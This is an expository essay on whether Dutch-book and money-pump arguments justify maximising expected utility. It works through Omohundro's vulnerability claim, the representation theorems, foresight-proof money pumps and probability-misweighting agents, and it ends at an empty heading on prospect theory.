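# Dutch-book arguments for maximising expected utility: roulette wheels, horse races and sure loss

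## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses without knowing how things will turn out. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. People often choose differently, so the theory needs a reason why anyone should choose this way. Dutch-book and money-pump arguments are attempts to supply one. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent with something it could have had for less. If every departure from expected utility theory exposes an agent to one or the other, the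 agent has a reason not to depart from it.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, made this claim in a series of talks in 2007 and 2008. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". He meant this to hold both at a roulette wheel, where the player knows the probabilities, and at a horse race, where two people can disagree about a horse's chances. He was interested in machines, and in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving software would come to approximate a rational economic agent, but the claim covers any agent that makes choices.

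### What Omohundro counts as a vulnerability

Omohundro's earliest talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (September 2007), is the most detailed of the talks on this point. In it, he describes a vulnerability as something that "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". The resources he had in mind are physical: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Every computation and physical act needs them, so an agent that wastes them gets less of whatever it wants. Money is not on his list, but worked examples nearly always use it because it buys the other resources and is easy to count.

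The definition does not mention a bookmaker, and an agent can waste its resources without one. Omohundro's example was a bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. The example fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because Omohundro judged the bird by whether it was producing more offspring, the criterion of natural selection. The definition concerns the bird's own perspective, and from that perspective the bird may have been defending its territory every day with complete success. We therefore have to say what an agent wants before we can say that it is wasting its resources. For example, a man who pays for petrol, drives in a circle and arrives home has lost something only if he did not enjoy the drive.

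Omohundro sorted choices into three classes. In the first, the agent knows exactly what each option will bring, and it is vulnerable if its preferences are circular. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one to the next. In the second, the agent knows the probabilities, as when it decides whether to bet on number 5 at roulette for a given payoff. In the third, it has to judge the probabilities itself, as when it bets on a horse race or considers whether one freeway will be quicker than another at a given time of day. He thought most real decisions were of the third kind, and he called the two uncertain classes "much more important" than choices among certain outcomes. But in his talk he worked through only the circular case. For the other two classes, he said only that the vulnerabilities take the form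 of "Dutch bets", his name for Dutch books, and referred listeners to a mathematical appendix in his paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007).

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A preference is an agent's ranking of two options. L ≻ M means that the agent strictly prefers L to M, L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them, and L ≿ M means that it likes L at least as much as M.

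A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to one. "£100 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is "£50 for certain", which gives a single outcome probability one. In a roulette lottery, everybody knows and agrees on the probabilities, as with a fair wheel. In a horse lottery, the prize depends on an event that has no agreed probability.

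Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.7 for £50 and 1 for £100. A certain £50 has an expected utility of 0.7, while a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent therefore takes the £50, though both options pay £50 on average. If the chance of winning the £100 rises to 80 per cent, the gamble's expected utility rises to 0.8 and the agent takes the gamble instead.

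Maximising expected utility is therefore not the same as maximising expected money. An agent who maximises expected utility can dislike risk in money, like it, or care only about chess games. But a single set of utilities must fit all the agent's choices, and probabilities must enter only as weights in the sum.

### The four axioms

Economists usually derive the formula from four conditions on preferences that look weaker and more natural than the formula itself. Below, aL + (1 − a)N stands for a mixture, meaning a wheel that gives the agent lottery L with probability a and lottery N otherwise.

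- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries. For every L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L (or both, in which case it is indifferent).
- Transitivity: the rankings chain together. If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that small chances of it swamp everything else. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that aL + (1 − a)N ≻ M and M ≻ bL + (1 − b)N. Some authors call this the Archimedean axiom.
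- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For every N, and every a above 0 and below 1, L ≿ M exactly when aL + (1 − a)N ≿ aM + (1 − a)N.

Suppose an agent prefers £100 to £50 and £50 to nothing. Continuity requires it to choose a gamble between £100 and nothing over a sure £50 if the chance of winning is high enough, and to choose the sure £50 if the chance is low enough. An agent that always chose the sure £50, however small the chance of getting nothing from the gamble, would break the axiom.

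The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. Suppose the agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo and must name one of them before the toss. On heads it gets the holiday it named, and on tails it gets a bicycle whatever it named. Its choice matters only on heads, where it prefers Rome, so it should name Rome. Many people find this argument compelling in the abstract but break the axiom when they see particular gambles, which makes independence the most contested of the four axioms.

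Completeness has drawn objections too. Omohundro briefly defended it at a Foresight workshop in November 2007, arguing that an agent may have to choose between any two outcomes, so it had better be able to compare them. This shows that the agent will end up with one of the two, but not obviously that it ranked them, since somebody forced to choose between two careers may pick one without judging it better.

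### What the two theorems conclude

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the original one in the 1940s, for known probabilities. The lecture slides *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) state it for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes: preferences are complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

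The core of the proof is a substitution. Suppose the best outcome is £100 and the worst is nothing. Continuity, with help from the other axioms, guarantees that there is some chance of £100 that the agent likes exactly as much as £50 for sure. If that chance is 70 per cent, the utility of £50 is defined as 0.7. Now consider a lottery giving £100 with probability 0.2, £50 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.3. By independence, the agent does not mind if the £50 prize is replaced with a ticket carrying a 70 per cent chance of £100. The lottery then offers only £100 or nothing, and the overall chance of £100 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best prize. Since the agent prefers a bigger chance to a smaller one, completeness and transitivity imply that it ranks the original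 lotteries by their expected utility.

A horse race has no agreed probabilities to put into the expected-utility sum. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to do so in 1963, by letting the prize on each horse be a ticket for a roulette wheel. The UCLA course notes *Subjective Probability* set out their result. The gamble [L₁, …, Lₘ] pays lottery L₁ if horse 1 wins, L₂ if horse 2 wins, and so on. The agent's preferences over roulette lotteries and its preferences over gambles on the race must both satisfy the conditions that yield a utility in the roulette case. Three further assumptions connect the two sets of preferences. First, replacing the prize on one horse with a prize the agent likes at least as much never makes the gamble worse. Second, if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers a gamble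 that pays the first lottery whichever horse wins to a gamble that pays the second whichever horse wins. Third, the agent does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

Under these assumptions there are probabilities π₁ to πₘ, adding up to one, such that the agent ranks gambles by

π₁u(L₁) + π₂u(L₂) + … + πₘu(Lₘ)

So long as the agent strictly prefers some lottery to another, only one set of probabilities fits its preferences. The construction in the notes shows where the probabilities come from. With the utility of £0 set at 0 and that of £100 at 1, a ticket that pays £100 if horse 1 wins and nothing otherwise has utility π₁, the agent's probability that horse 1 wins. If the agent values the ticket as much as a 60 per cent chance of £100 on the wheel, π₁ is 0.6. If only two horses run and £50 has utility 0.7, a gamble that pays £100 if horse 1 wins and £50 if horse 2 wins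 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

An agent can satisfy both theorems without having any of these numbers in mind, or even having heard of utility. The conclusion in the notes is that the decision maker behaves "as if" the probabilities were known and he preferred the higher expected utility.

### The step from violation to loss

These theorems show that an agent who obeys the axioms can be described as a maximiser, and that an agent who breaks one of them cannot be described as a maximiser of the required kind. Neither proof involves a second party, a price, an order of events or a resource that gets used up. The fact that no utility function fits an agent's choices therefore does not imply that the agent will ever lose money.

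Omohundro gave different accounts of where this argument comes from. At the Singularity Summit, the earliest of these talks, he said that the original theories "were all axiomatic". Their inventors listed what one had to agree to in order to be rational and derived the decision rule from the list. He saw no reason why an AI system that had evolved in some complicated way should obey anybody's list. He thought it would be a much stronger argument to show that a system loses something by disobeying it, so he had reformulated the theory in terms of vulnerabilities. At Stanford in October 2007, however, he described the loss of resources without benefit as the basic content of the expected utility theorem "of von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann". He credited the result to the theorem again at the Foresight workshop in November, where he added Savage's name, and in March 2008, in the conference talk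 published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009).

The Summit version is accurate. It is also the earliest, so the later wording was probably shorthand; Omohundro had ten minutes at the 2008 conference. *AI prediction case study 5*, a forum post that critically examines his predictions, repeats the shorthand by crediting the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem itself with demonstrating that processes which do not maximise expected utility are exploitable. At the Summit, Omohundro claimed a theorem of his own, that an agent with none of the vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. Equivalently, every agent that does not maximise expected utility has at least one vulnerability. This is a much larger claim than the classical theorems make, and it needs a separate proof.

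The classical theorems show that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility with known probabilities breaks at least one of the four axioms. A trap for each axiom would therefore catch all of these agents, without a separate trap for each of the endlessly many ways to fail. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a leading defender of this strategy, tries to build a money pump for each axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He judges that he has compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and a strong form of independence, but for continuity he has only something that is "almost" a money pump. By his own account, then, the strategy falls a little short even for roulette wheels, where the probabilities are known. For horse races, its defenders must also justify Anscombe and Aumann's extra assumptions.

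In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) divides the classic money-pump argument against circular preferences into two steps, from the preferences to the possibility of exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. He notes that philosophers have disputed both. An agent might have the preferences and still decline the trades. Or it might accept them and lose, and someone could reply that it was unlucky in its trading partners rather than irrational.

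The Dutch-book argument about degrees of belief has a similar structure. The post *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) breaks it into three premises. "Ramsey's Thesis" connects how strongly an agent believes something with the prices it will pay for bets on it. The "Dutch Book Theorem" is the mathematical result that beliefs that break the laws of probability lead to prices at which the agent can only lose. The "Domination Thesis" is the claim that beliefs are irrational if they require an agent to choose a dominated option, meaning one that leaves it worse off than some alternative whatever happens. Because the theorem is proven, an objector has to deny either that the beliefs commit the agent to the bets or that this commitment makes the beliefs irrational.

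### Sure loss, loss on average and possible loss

Some kinds of loss are more serious than others, and bets on a European roulette wheel can produce all the kinds that matter here. The wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1.

A roulette player who bets £1 on number 5 wins £35 with probability 1/37 and loses £1 with probability 36/37. The average result is a loss of 1/37 of a pound, a little under 3p, but the player may still win a lot of money on any given night.

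A player who bets £1 on every number stakes £37. Exactly one number wins, and the casino pays £36, the winnings plus the returned stake. Wherever the ball lands, the player ends up £1 worse off than if they had not bet. This is a sure loss, meaning that the agent ends up worse off in every possible case than under another available option.

Finally, suppose a careless casino offers 40 to 1 on number 5. A £1 bet then gains about 11p on average, though it still loses in 36 spins out of 37. Nearly every gamble worth taking could lose, so the mere possibility of a loss is no reason to criticise the person who took it.

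Loss on average is harder to assess. Somebody who pays £120 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000 gives up £20 on average, because the expected payout is only £100. Buying the insurance can still maximise expected utility if the buyer dislikes risk enough, so losing money on average can be rational by the theory's own standard. If the average is measured in utility instead, every agent that fails to maximise expected utility loses on average by definition, and an argument built on this would assume its conclusion. The problem is somewhat less serious for long runs of similar bets, because an average loss then becomes nearly certain, but this helps only where the bets do repeat and the agent can survive the bad stretches.

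Sure loss avoids the circularity because one can check for it without using probabilities, by confirming that the agent ends up worse off in every case. This matters most in horse races, where a loss "on average" depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the average. A bettor who has bought a ticket on every horse can compare the outlay with the payout without holding any opinion about the horses. The strongest versions of the argument therefore require sure loss. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, states the argument he draws from Omohundro in terms of trades that lead to a guaranteed loss. Omohundro's own phrase, losing resources with no compensating benefit, is looser. A reader could take it to include a loss on average, in which case the argument would prove less than it seems to.

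### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A money pump takes time, so its success depends on how the agent treats its own future choices. A naive agent ignores them. A sophisticated agent predicts them and plans around them. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes such agents as using backward induction, which means working out what they would do at the last choice, using that to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. A resolute agent carries out the plan it first judged best, even if it later prefers something else. Suppose that on Monday an agent can pay £1 to reserve a theatre seat for Friday, with another £20 due at the door. On Monday it would love to go, but by Friday it will be tired and prefer to stay at home. The naive agent pays the £1, then stays at home and loses it. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would stay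 at home, so it doesn't reserve the seat. The resolute agent pays the £1 and goes on Friday even if it is tired.

Only the naive agent has wasted anything. The other two avoid the loss through foresight or resoluteness, and Gustafsson counts both among the influential objections to money-pump arguments. He spends a chapter of his book opposing resolute choice. A pump that catches only naive agents is evidence against the combination of odd preferences and no foresight, and the agent could escape by fixing either. To count against the preferences themselves, a pump has to catch an agent that foresees it. It must also work against an agent that has made a plan and intends to keep it, unless there is some independent reason to think such plans irrational.

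### What to ask of each case

A claim that some agent will lose its money can be wrong in several ways, most of which can be found by asking what the bookmaker must know, what the agent must accept, and exactly what the agent loses.

The bookmaker has to know something about the agent, or at least happen to offer the right bets. Omohundro thought that adversaries would take the trouble to find out, since they have an incentive to find irrationalities and "home in on them". The bookmaker must not have better information about the wheel or the horses. A crook who knows that a race is fixed can take money from a perfectly rational bettor, but that loss comes from the bettor's ignorance of the fix and isn't evidence about the bettor's preferences. In a proper Dutch book, the agent's own odds or rankings are enough to construct the bets.

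A Dutch book works only if the agent would take the bets and go on taking them. Plenty of gamblers will put £1 on a single number at 35 to 1, but that doesn't mean they will bet on all 37 numbers in the same spin. Somebody who has already covered 36 can see that the next chip completes a certain loss, and can stop. The casino's sure profit therefore depends on a player who judges each bet by itself and never considers them together. Many Dutch books assume that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together, and this assumption is often more questionable than the odds. Money-pump arguments commonly also assume that an agent which prefers one thing to another will pay a small sum to swap them.

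A loss counts as a sure loss in the relevant sense only if the agent could have avoided losing. The player who covers the table ends up £1 worse off than if he had stayed in the bar. If every option open to him had cost at least £1, he would not have suffered a sure loss in this sense, however much he lost. The size of the loss also matters, although it plays no part in the formal argument. Circular preferences can in principle cost an agent everything it owns, while a single Dutch book may cost it only £1, once.

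## An agent with circular preferences

Omohundro's traveller, who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, wastes time and energy driving in circles. The loss is easier to count if somebody charges him for each move. Suppose he will spend next year in one of the three towns. He has $100 and a lease in Palo Alto, and a broker will swap his lease for one in another town for $1. He pays $1 to swap Palo Alto for San Francisco, $1 to swap San Francisco for Berkeley, and $1 to swap Berkeley for Palo Alto. He now has his original lease and $97, and after 33 such rounds he will have $1.

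The broker did not lie to him, and he preferred each new lease to the one he gave up, even at the price he paid to swap. The example uses leases because a man who trades one away before the year begins gets nothing from having held it, whereas a driver may enjoy the trip.

### Mr S. and the department head

The standard money pump grew out of a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the prestige outweighs $500, but he prefers the lowest rank to the highest, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. A cynical department head takes a bribe to move him from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move him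 from associate to full professor. As Mr S. walks away, the head remembers that Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too.

Davidson and colleagues admit that there may be a good reason for each of Mr S.'s comparisons. Circular preferences can also arise because people miss small differences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

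The bribes supplemented the main argument of 1955, which was that a rational choice picks an option that the chooser ranks below no other. Mr S. has no such option. But an agent can fall back on a less demanding rule, and Gustafsson considers one that excludes an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. Under this rule, the traveller may pick any of the three towns. He may not pick Palo Alto with $1 missing, because Palo Alto with the dollar beats both that option and Berkeley. Since the rule lets him choose, the case against his preferences has to rest on the money he loses by trading.

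### Seeing the offers coming

The traveller lost his money by treating each swap as though it were the last. If he knows about all three in advance, he can see that they will leave him back in Palo Alto and $3 poorer, and he can decline the first. Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, accept that foresight defeats the standard pump. They also insist that the agent know the offers in advance, so that the broker knows nothing about them that the agent doesn't.

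A traveller who reasons backwards takes the first swap and refuses the second. He knows that at the third swap he would pay to exchange Berkeley for Palo Alto, so accepting the second would leave him in Palo Alto with $97. He would rather stay in San Francisco with $99. At the first swap he is therefore choosing between San Francisco with $99 and Palo Alto with $100, and he pays the dollar to move to San Francisco, which he prefers. The broker gets nothing more from him. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reaches the same result with swaps at a penny each.

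Making a plan will not save him unless he also predicts whether he will keep to it. Suppose he decides at the start to stop in Berkeley after two swaps. Once he holds the Berkeley lease, he can no longer keep Palo Alto for free, so the last offer looks attractive and he takes it.

### Pumps that work on an agent with foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, answered the objection with a more persistent broker, who makes offers in three rounds and repeats any offer the traveller refuses. To keep the sums short, suppose the first two swaps are free and the swap from Berkeley to Palo Alto costs $1.

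In the last round, the traveller accepts whatever swap is on offer. If he reaches the second round holding San Francisco, accepting Berkeley leads to Palo Alto with $99. Refusing it leads to Berkeley, because the broker will offer it again. He prefers Palo Alto with $99, so he accepts. If he refused the first swap, he reaches the second round still holding Palo Alto. Accepting San Francisco then leads to Berkeley, while refusing it leads to San Francisco, so he accepts and finishes in Berkeley. His first choice is therefore between Palo Alto with $99 and Berkeley with $100. He chooses Palo Alto, makes all three swaps, and pays $1 for the lease he already had.

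This calculation depends on what the traveller expects of himself after a mistake. Suppose he believes that accepting the first swap would be a mistake, and that he would then make others and get stuck in San Francisco. Refusing still leads to Berkeley, which he prefers, so he should refuse, and accepting would be a mistake, as he believed. His beliefs are consistent, and he avoids the pump. Ruling out these beliefs would require the strong assumption that he keeps trusting his own judgement after seeing it fail.

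Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, found a decision problem that does not need this assumption, but in it the agent only misses a gain. The broker offers free swaps from Palo Alto to Berkeley, then to San Francisco, then back to Palo Alto with a $1 bonus, and stops making offers once the traveller refuses one. The traveller would refuse the last swap, because he prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto even with the bonus. He would therefore also refuse the second, so he refuses the first. He stays in Palo Alto without the dollar he would have earned by accepting all three swaps. This is a sure loss, since a better course was open to him, but Gustafsson does not count a missed gain as evidence of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, each worth more than the last, with a penalty for accepting them all. Anybody who prefers more money to less must miss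 a sure gain somewhere in that series.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz changed the setup so that the agent pays. In their Upfront Money Pump, the traveller again starts with the Palo Alto lease and $100, and the dealing ends as soon as he accepts an offer. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps both.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep Palo Alto and end the dealing | Palo Alto, $99 | Berkeley, $100 | Accept |
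| 2. Swap Palo Alto for Berkeley, free | Berkeley, $100 | San Francisco, $100 | Accept |
| 3. Swap Palo Alto for San Francisco, free | San Francisco, $100 | Palo Alto, $100 | Accept |

He reasons from the bottom row upwards. He would take San Francisco at the third offer, so refusing the second would leave him with San Francisco. He prefers Berkeley, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would therefore leave him with Berkeley, and he prefers Palo Alto even at a cost of $1. He pays the dollar at the first offer, although he could have kept everything by refusing all three.

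The advantage of this pump is that it requires no assumption about how the traveller would behave after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third offer without making a mistake. He would then still be rational and trust himself, and at the second offer he would have foreseen taking San Francisco at the third. Refusing Berkeley would therefore have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without making a mistake. He would take Berkeley there and would have foreseen this at the first offer, so refusing to pay the dollar would have been a mistake, which is again a contradiction. Paying is therefore the only rational choice.

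If the traveller always keeps the same preference when the preferred option costs one cent more, however much the options already cost, a longer series of the same kind can in principle raise his loss from a dollar to any amount. A series of about a hundred million offers makes him pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer, though a traveller with only $100 could not pay.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a pump by the philosopher Tom Dougherty that requires no backward reasoning. The traveller holds a week's stay in each town. He swaps a Palo Alto week for a San Francisco week, a San Francisco week for a Berkeley week, and a Berkeley week plus $1 for a Palo Alto week. Each swap improves his holdings whatever he does about the others, but together they leave him with the same three weeks and $1 less. The pump works only if his desire for another week in a town does not depend on how many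 he already has there, which is unlikely for holidays. His choice about one swap must also not affect his later choices.

### From the loss to a charge of irrationality

For the Upfront Money Pump to work, the traveller must know every offer in advance and keep the same preferences throughout. He must be willing to give up something, however little, to get what he prefers. At each offer he must compare only the outcomes he can still reach, a condition Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. As long as he has made no mistake, he must choose rationally and trust himself to keep doing so.

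In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses two more premises to argue from the loss to the irrationality of the preferences. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to meet such a broker, and he says he is not trying to show that circular preferences tend to have bad effects. Omohundro does need to show that, because he predicts that real systems will lose resources and change as a result. His example of a driver who wastes petrol without any broker is closer to a real loss, but a little foresight would help such a driver.

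Rabinowicz himself questioned in 2000 whether exploitability must prove irrationality, and he and Gustafsson left the matter open twenty years later.

One could also defend the traveller's payment. At the first offer, he cannot make his later self turn down San Francisco, so he can't keep Palo Alto for free, and paying $1 is the best he can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves. This reply seems right. A traveller who ranked the three towns from best to worst could get the same three offers and pay nothing, so this traveller loses the dollar because his preferences are circular.

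### Refusing to pay or to trade

The traveller might say that he prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto but would not pay a cent to move. No money pump would then work on him. But if he would not give up even the smallest amount of money, time or effort to move, it is hard to see what his preference amounts to. Davidson and colleagues suggested that an economist might treat a man's willingness to work longer for one thing than for another as conclusive evidence that he prefers it. By that test, the traveller has no preference between the towns.

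He might instead refuse all three offers because he remembers where he started. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this kind of doubt about the standard assumptions, without defending circular preferences. To keep Palo Alto without paying, the traveller has to turn down San Francisco at the third offer, even though he prefers it and no later offer can leave him worse off. A resolute agent would turn it down, but it would be acting against its preference at that moment.

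A milder policy is to avoid any step that could lead to an outcome he would not choose from the full range of plans. He would then refuse to pay the first dollar and, reasoning as before about the other two offers, finish in Berkeley. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, and he builds a further pump out of gambles to exploit such an agent. In the three-offer case, however, the traveller keeps his money but gives up an outcome he prefers, Palo Alto with $99, which he could have had for certain.

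### Letting preferences depend on the menu or the past

Some apparent circles come from leaving out part of what the agent cares about. Gustafsson discusses somebody who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home feels cowardly to this person when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two different outcomes, and no circle remains once we separate them. These preferences look sensible, and a trader who treated each option as the same outcome in every choice would misunderstand them.

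The escape has a limit. This person reasonably cares about cowardice, not the list of alternatives, so we can still ask how he ranks mountaineering against staying at home without being a coward. If he prefers mountaineering even then, his preferences are circular again and the money pump works against him.

The traveller could also care about his own past choices. Whichever of Berkeley and Palo Alto he prefers in general, he might hate paying for a lease he could have kept. The forum discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* lists among the pump's substantive assumptions that past trades do not influence his preferences in this way. Gustafsson answers that the traveller is honouring a sunk cost. By the third swap of the standard pump, he has already lost the chance to keep Palo Alto for free, so that loss gives him no reason to turn down a lease he wants. This is persuasive for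 the standard pump, but less so for the Upfront Money Pump, where he can still keep Palo Alto for free when the broker asks for the dollar. Gustafsson says that the traveller can foresee that he will not keep it, and should treat its loss as a cost that will be sunk. But only his own later choices would prevent him from keeping it, and it does not seem obviously irrational to mind being made a fool of by a broker.

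### Describing the outcomes more finely

We can remove any circle of preferences if we separate outcomes freely enough. Davidson and colleagues separated them by time. If a man prefers A to B today but B to A tomorrow, they treated A today and A tomorrow as different alternatives, so his preferences stay transitive. They were defending transitivity against cases where people change their minds, but the same method removes the traveller's circle if we treat Palo Alto before the trades and Palo Alto after them as different outcomes.

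If there were no limit on how outcomes could be described, no sequence of choices could show that an agent was irrational, and a ban on circular preferences would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Two outcomes can then differ because one involves cowardice, but not merely because the agent once made a plan in one of them.

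This limit creates a problem, because somebody has to decide what an agent may rationally care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this takes him beyond purely formal decision theory. The problem is worse for Omohundro. He wanted an argument that did not depend on a list of rules, and a rule about which differences may matter to an agent belongs on such a list. An agent that sincerely cares how it got its lease has wasted nothing by its own standards.

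### From circles to transitivity

If the agent cares only about the town and the money, the case against circular preferences is strong and applies to circles of any length. The broker first offers to end the dealing for a small payment, then offers the other options one at a time, in the order of the circle.

Transitivity is harder to defend with a money pump, because an agent can violate it without a full circle of strict preferences. Suppose a second traveller prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, but is indifferent between Berkeley and San Francisco and between San Francisco and Palo Alto. The earlier pump fails because he has no reason to accept some of the offers. Gustafsson breaks the ties with small costs. Suppose the traveller would still prefer Palo Alto to Berkeley if Palo Alto cost him $2. He should then prefer Berkeley to San Francisco at a cost of $1, and San Francisco at a cost of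 $1 to Palo Alto at a cost of $2. These three preferences form a circle that the broker can exploit.

The remedy depends on $1 being enough to break a tie, which is close to assuming transitivity in the first place. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that ties this stubborn expose the agent to the pump he uses against missing preferences. He also has a second route, which uses three tickets whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

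| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Palo Alto | Berkeley | San Francisco |
| Ticket 2 | Berkeley | San Francisco | Palo Alto |
| Ticket 3 | San Francisco | Palo Alto | Berkeley |

The second traveller likes ticket 1 at least as much as ticket 2 in every event, and strictly more in the first. The same is true of ticket 2 over ticket 3, with the strict preference in the third event, and of ticket 3 over ticket 1, with the strict preference in the second. If he prefers a ticket that is never worse than another and sometimes better, his strict preferences over the tickets form a circle. Both routes also require completeness, so the argument for full transitivity depends on the argument that an agent must be able to rank everything.

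The three tickets involve chance, but the traveller only has to judge that each event could happen, not how likely it is. An agent could rank Palo Alto, Berkeley and San Francisco without any circularity and still treat a 1 per cent chance of the best town as though it were 10 per cent. Offering the agent one town in exchange for another would not reveal this, let alone make the agent lose money because of it.

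## An agent that misweights each probability at a roulette wheel

Suppose an agent prefers more money to less and knows the chances on a roulette wheel exactly, but values a gamble by multiplying each prize by the square of its probability and adding up the results. It values a certain £60 at £60, because the probability is 1 and 1² is 1.

The wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and no zero. The agent holds a ticket that pays £100 on red and £101 on black, and values it at 0.25 × £100 + 0.25 × £101 = £50.25. A trader offers £60 for the ticket and the agent accepts. Selling loses the agent £40 if the ball lands on red and £41 if it lands on black.

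The traveller with circular preferences could try to avoid the loss by foreseeing later offers or sticking to a plan. This agent faces a single offer and loses by taking the option it values more. The trader can also increase the loss by varying the prizes. If each of the 36 pockets pays a different sum, from £100.00 to £100.35 in steps of a penny, the agent values the ticket at £2.78 and will sell it for £3.

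An agent that overweights probabilities is no safer. If it takes the square root of each probability, it values the original ticket at 0.707 × £201, or about £142, so it would pay £140 for a ticket that cannot return more than £101.

### Why separate weights cause a sure loss

The squaring agent gives a sure sum a weight of 1, but it gives red and black a weight of 0.25 each. These two weights add up to only 0.5, so the agent values the ticket at about half of what the ticket is certain to pay.

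Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains the fault with a picture. Each prize is a column whose height is the prize and whose width is its weight, so the total area is the value of the gamble. As the prize on black falls gradually from £101, the area at first shrinks slightly, as it should. But when the prize reaches £100, red and black pay the same, and their columns merge into one for a prize with probability 1. This column has a width of 1, while the separate columns had a combined width of 0.5, so the value jumps from £50 to £100. The agent would therefore pay £49 to have the prize on black cut from £101 to £100.

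Every other way of misweighting probabilities leads to the same trouble as squaring. Let w(p) be the weight an agent gives to a probability p, where w(0) = 0, w(1) = 1 and a higher probability never gets a lower weight. Suppose the weights add up to one however we divide the wheel. Divide it into three parts with probabilities p, q and r, then merge the first two. The weights add up to one before and after, so w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q). A half must therefore have weight ½, a third ⅓, and so on for every fraction. Since w never decreases, w(p) = p for the probabilities between the fractions too.

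Any agent that misweights probabilities must therefore have some division of the wheel on which its weights do not add up to one. A trader can design a ticket that pays a slightly different prize on each part, all within pennies of £100. If the weights add up to less than one, the agent will sell the ticket for less than its smallest prize. If they add up to more than one, it will buy the ticket for more than its largest prize. A curved utility for money changes the amounts, but the agent can still be led into a sure loss.

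The agent could reply that it will count red and black separately even when they pay the same. A certain £60 then becomes £60 on red and £60 on black, which it values at £30, so it keeps its ticket. But if it counted all 36 pockets separately, it would value the same £60 at £1.67, so a trader could change the agent's price by changing how the gamble is described. To prevent this, the agent would have to keep to one division of the wheel. If it chooses red and black, it ranks gambles on colour exactly as it would if it gave each colour its correct weight of 0.5.

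### How prospect theory handled the problem

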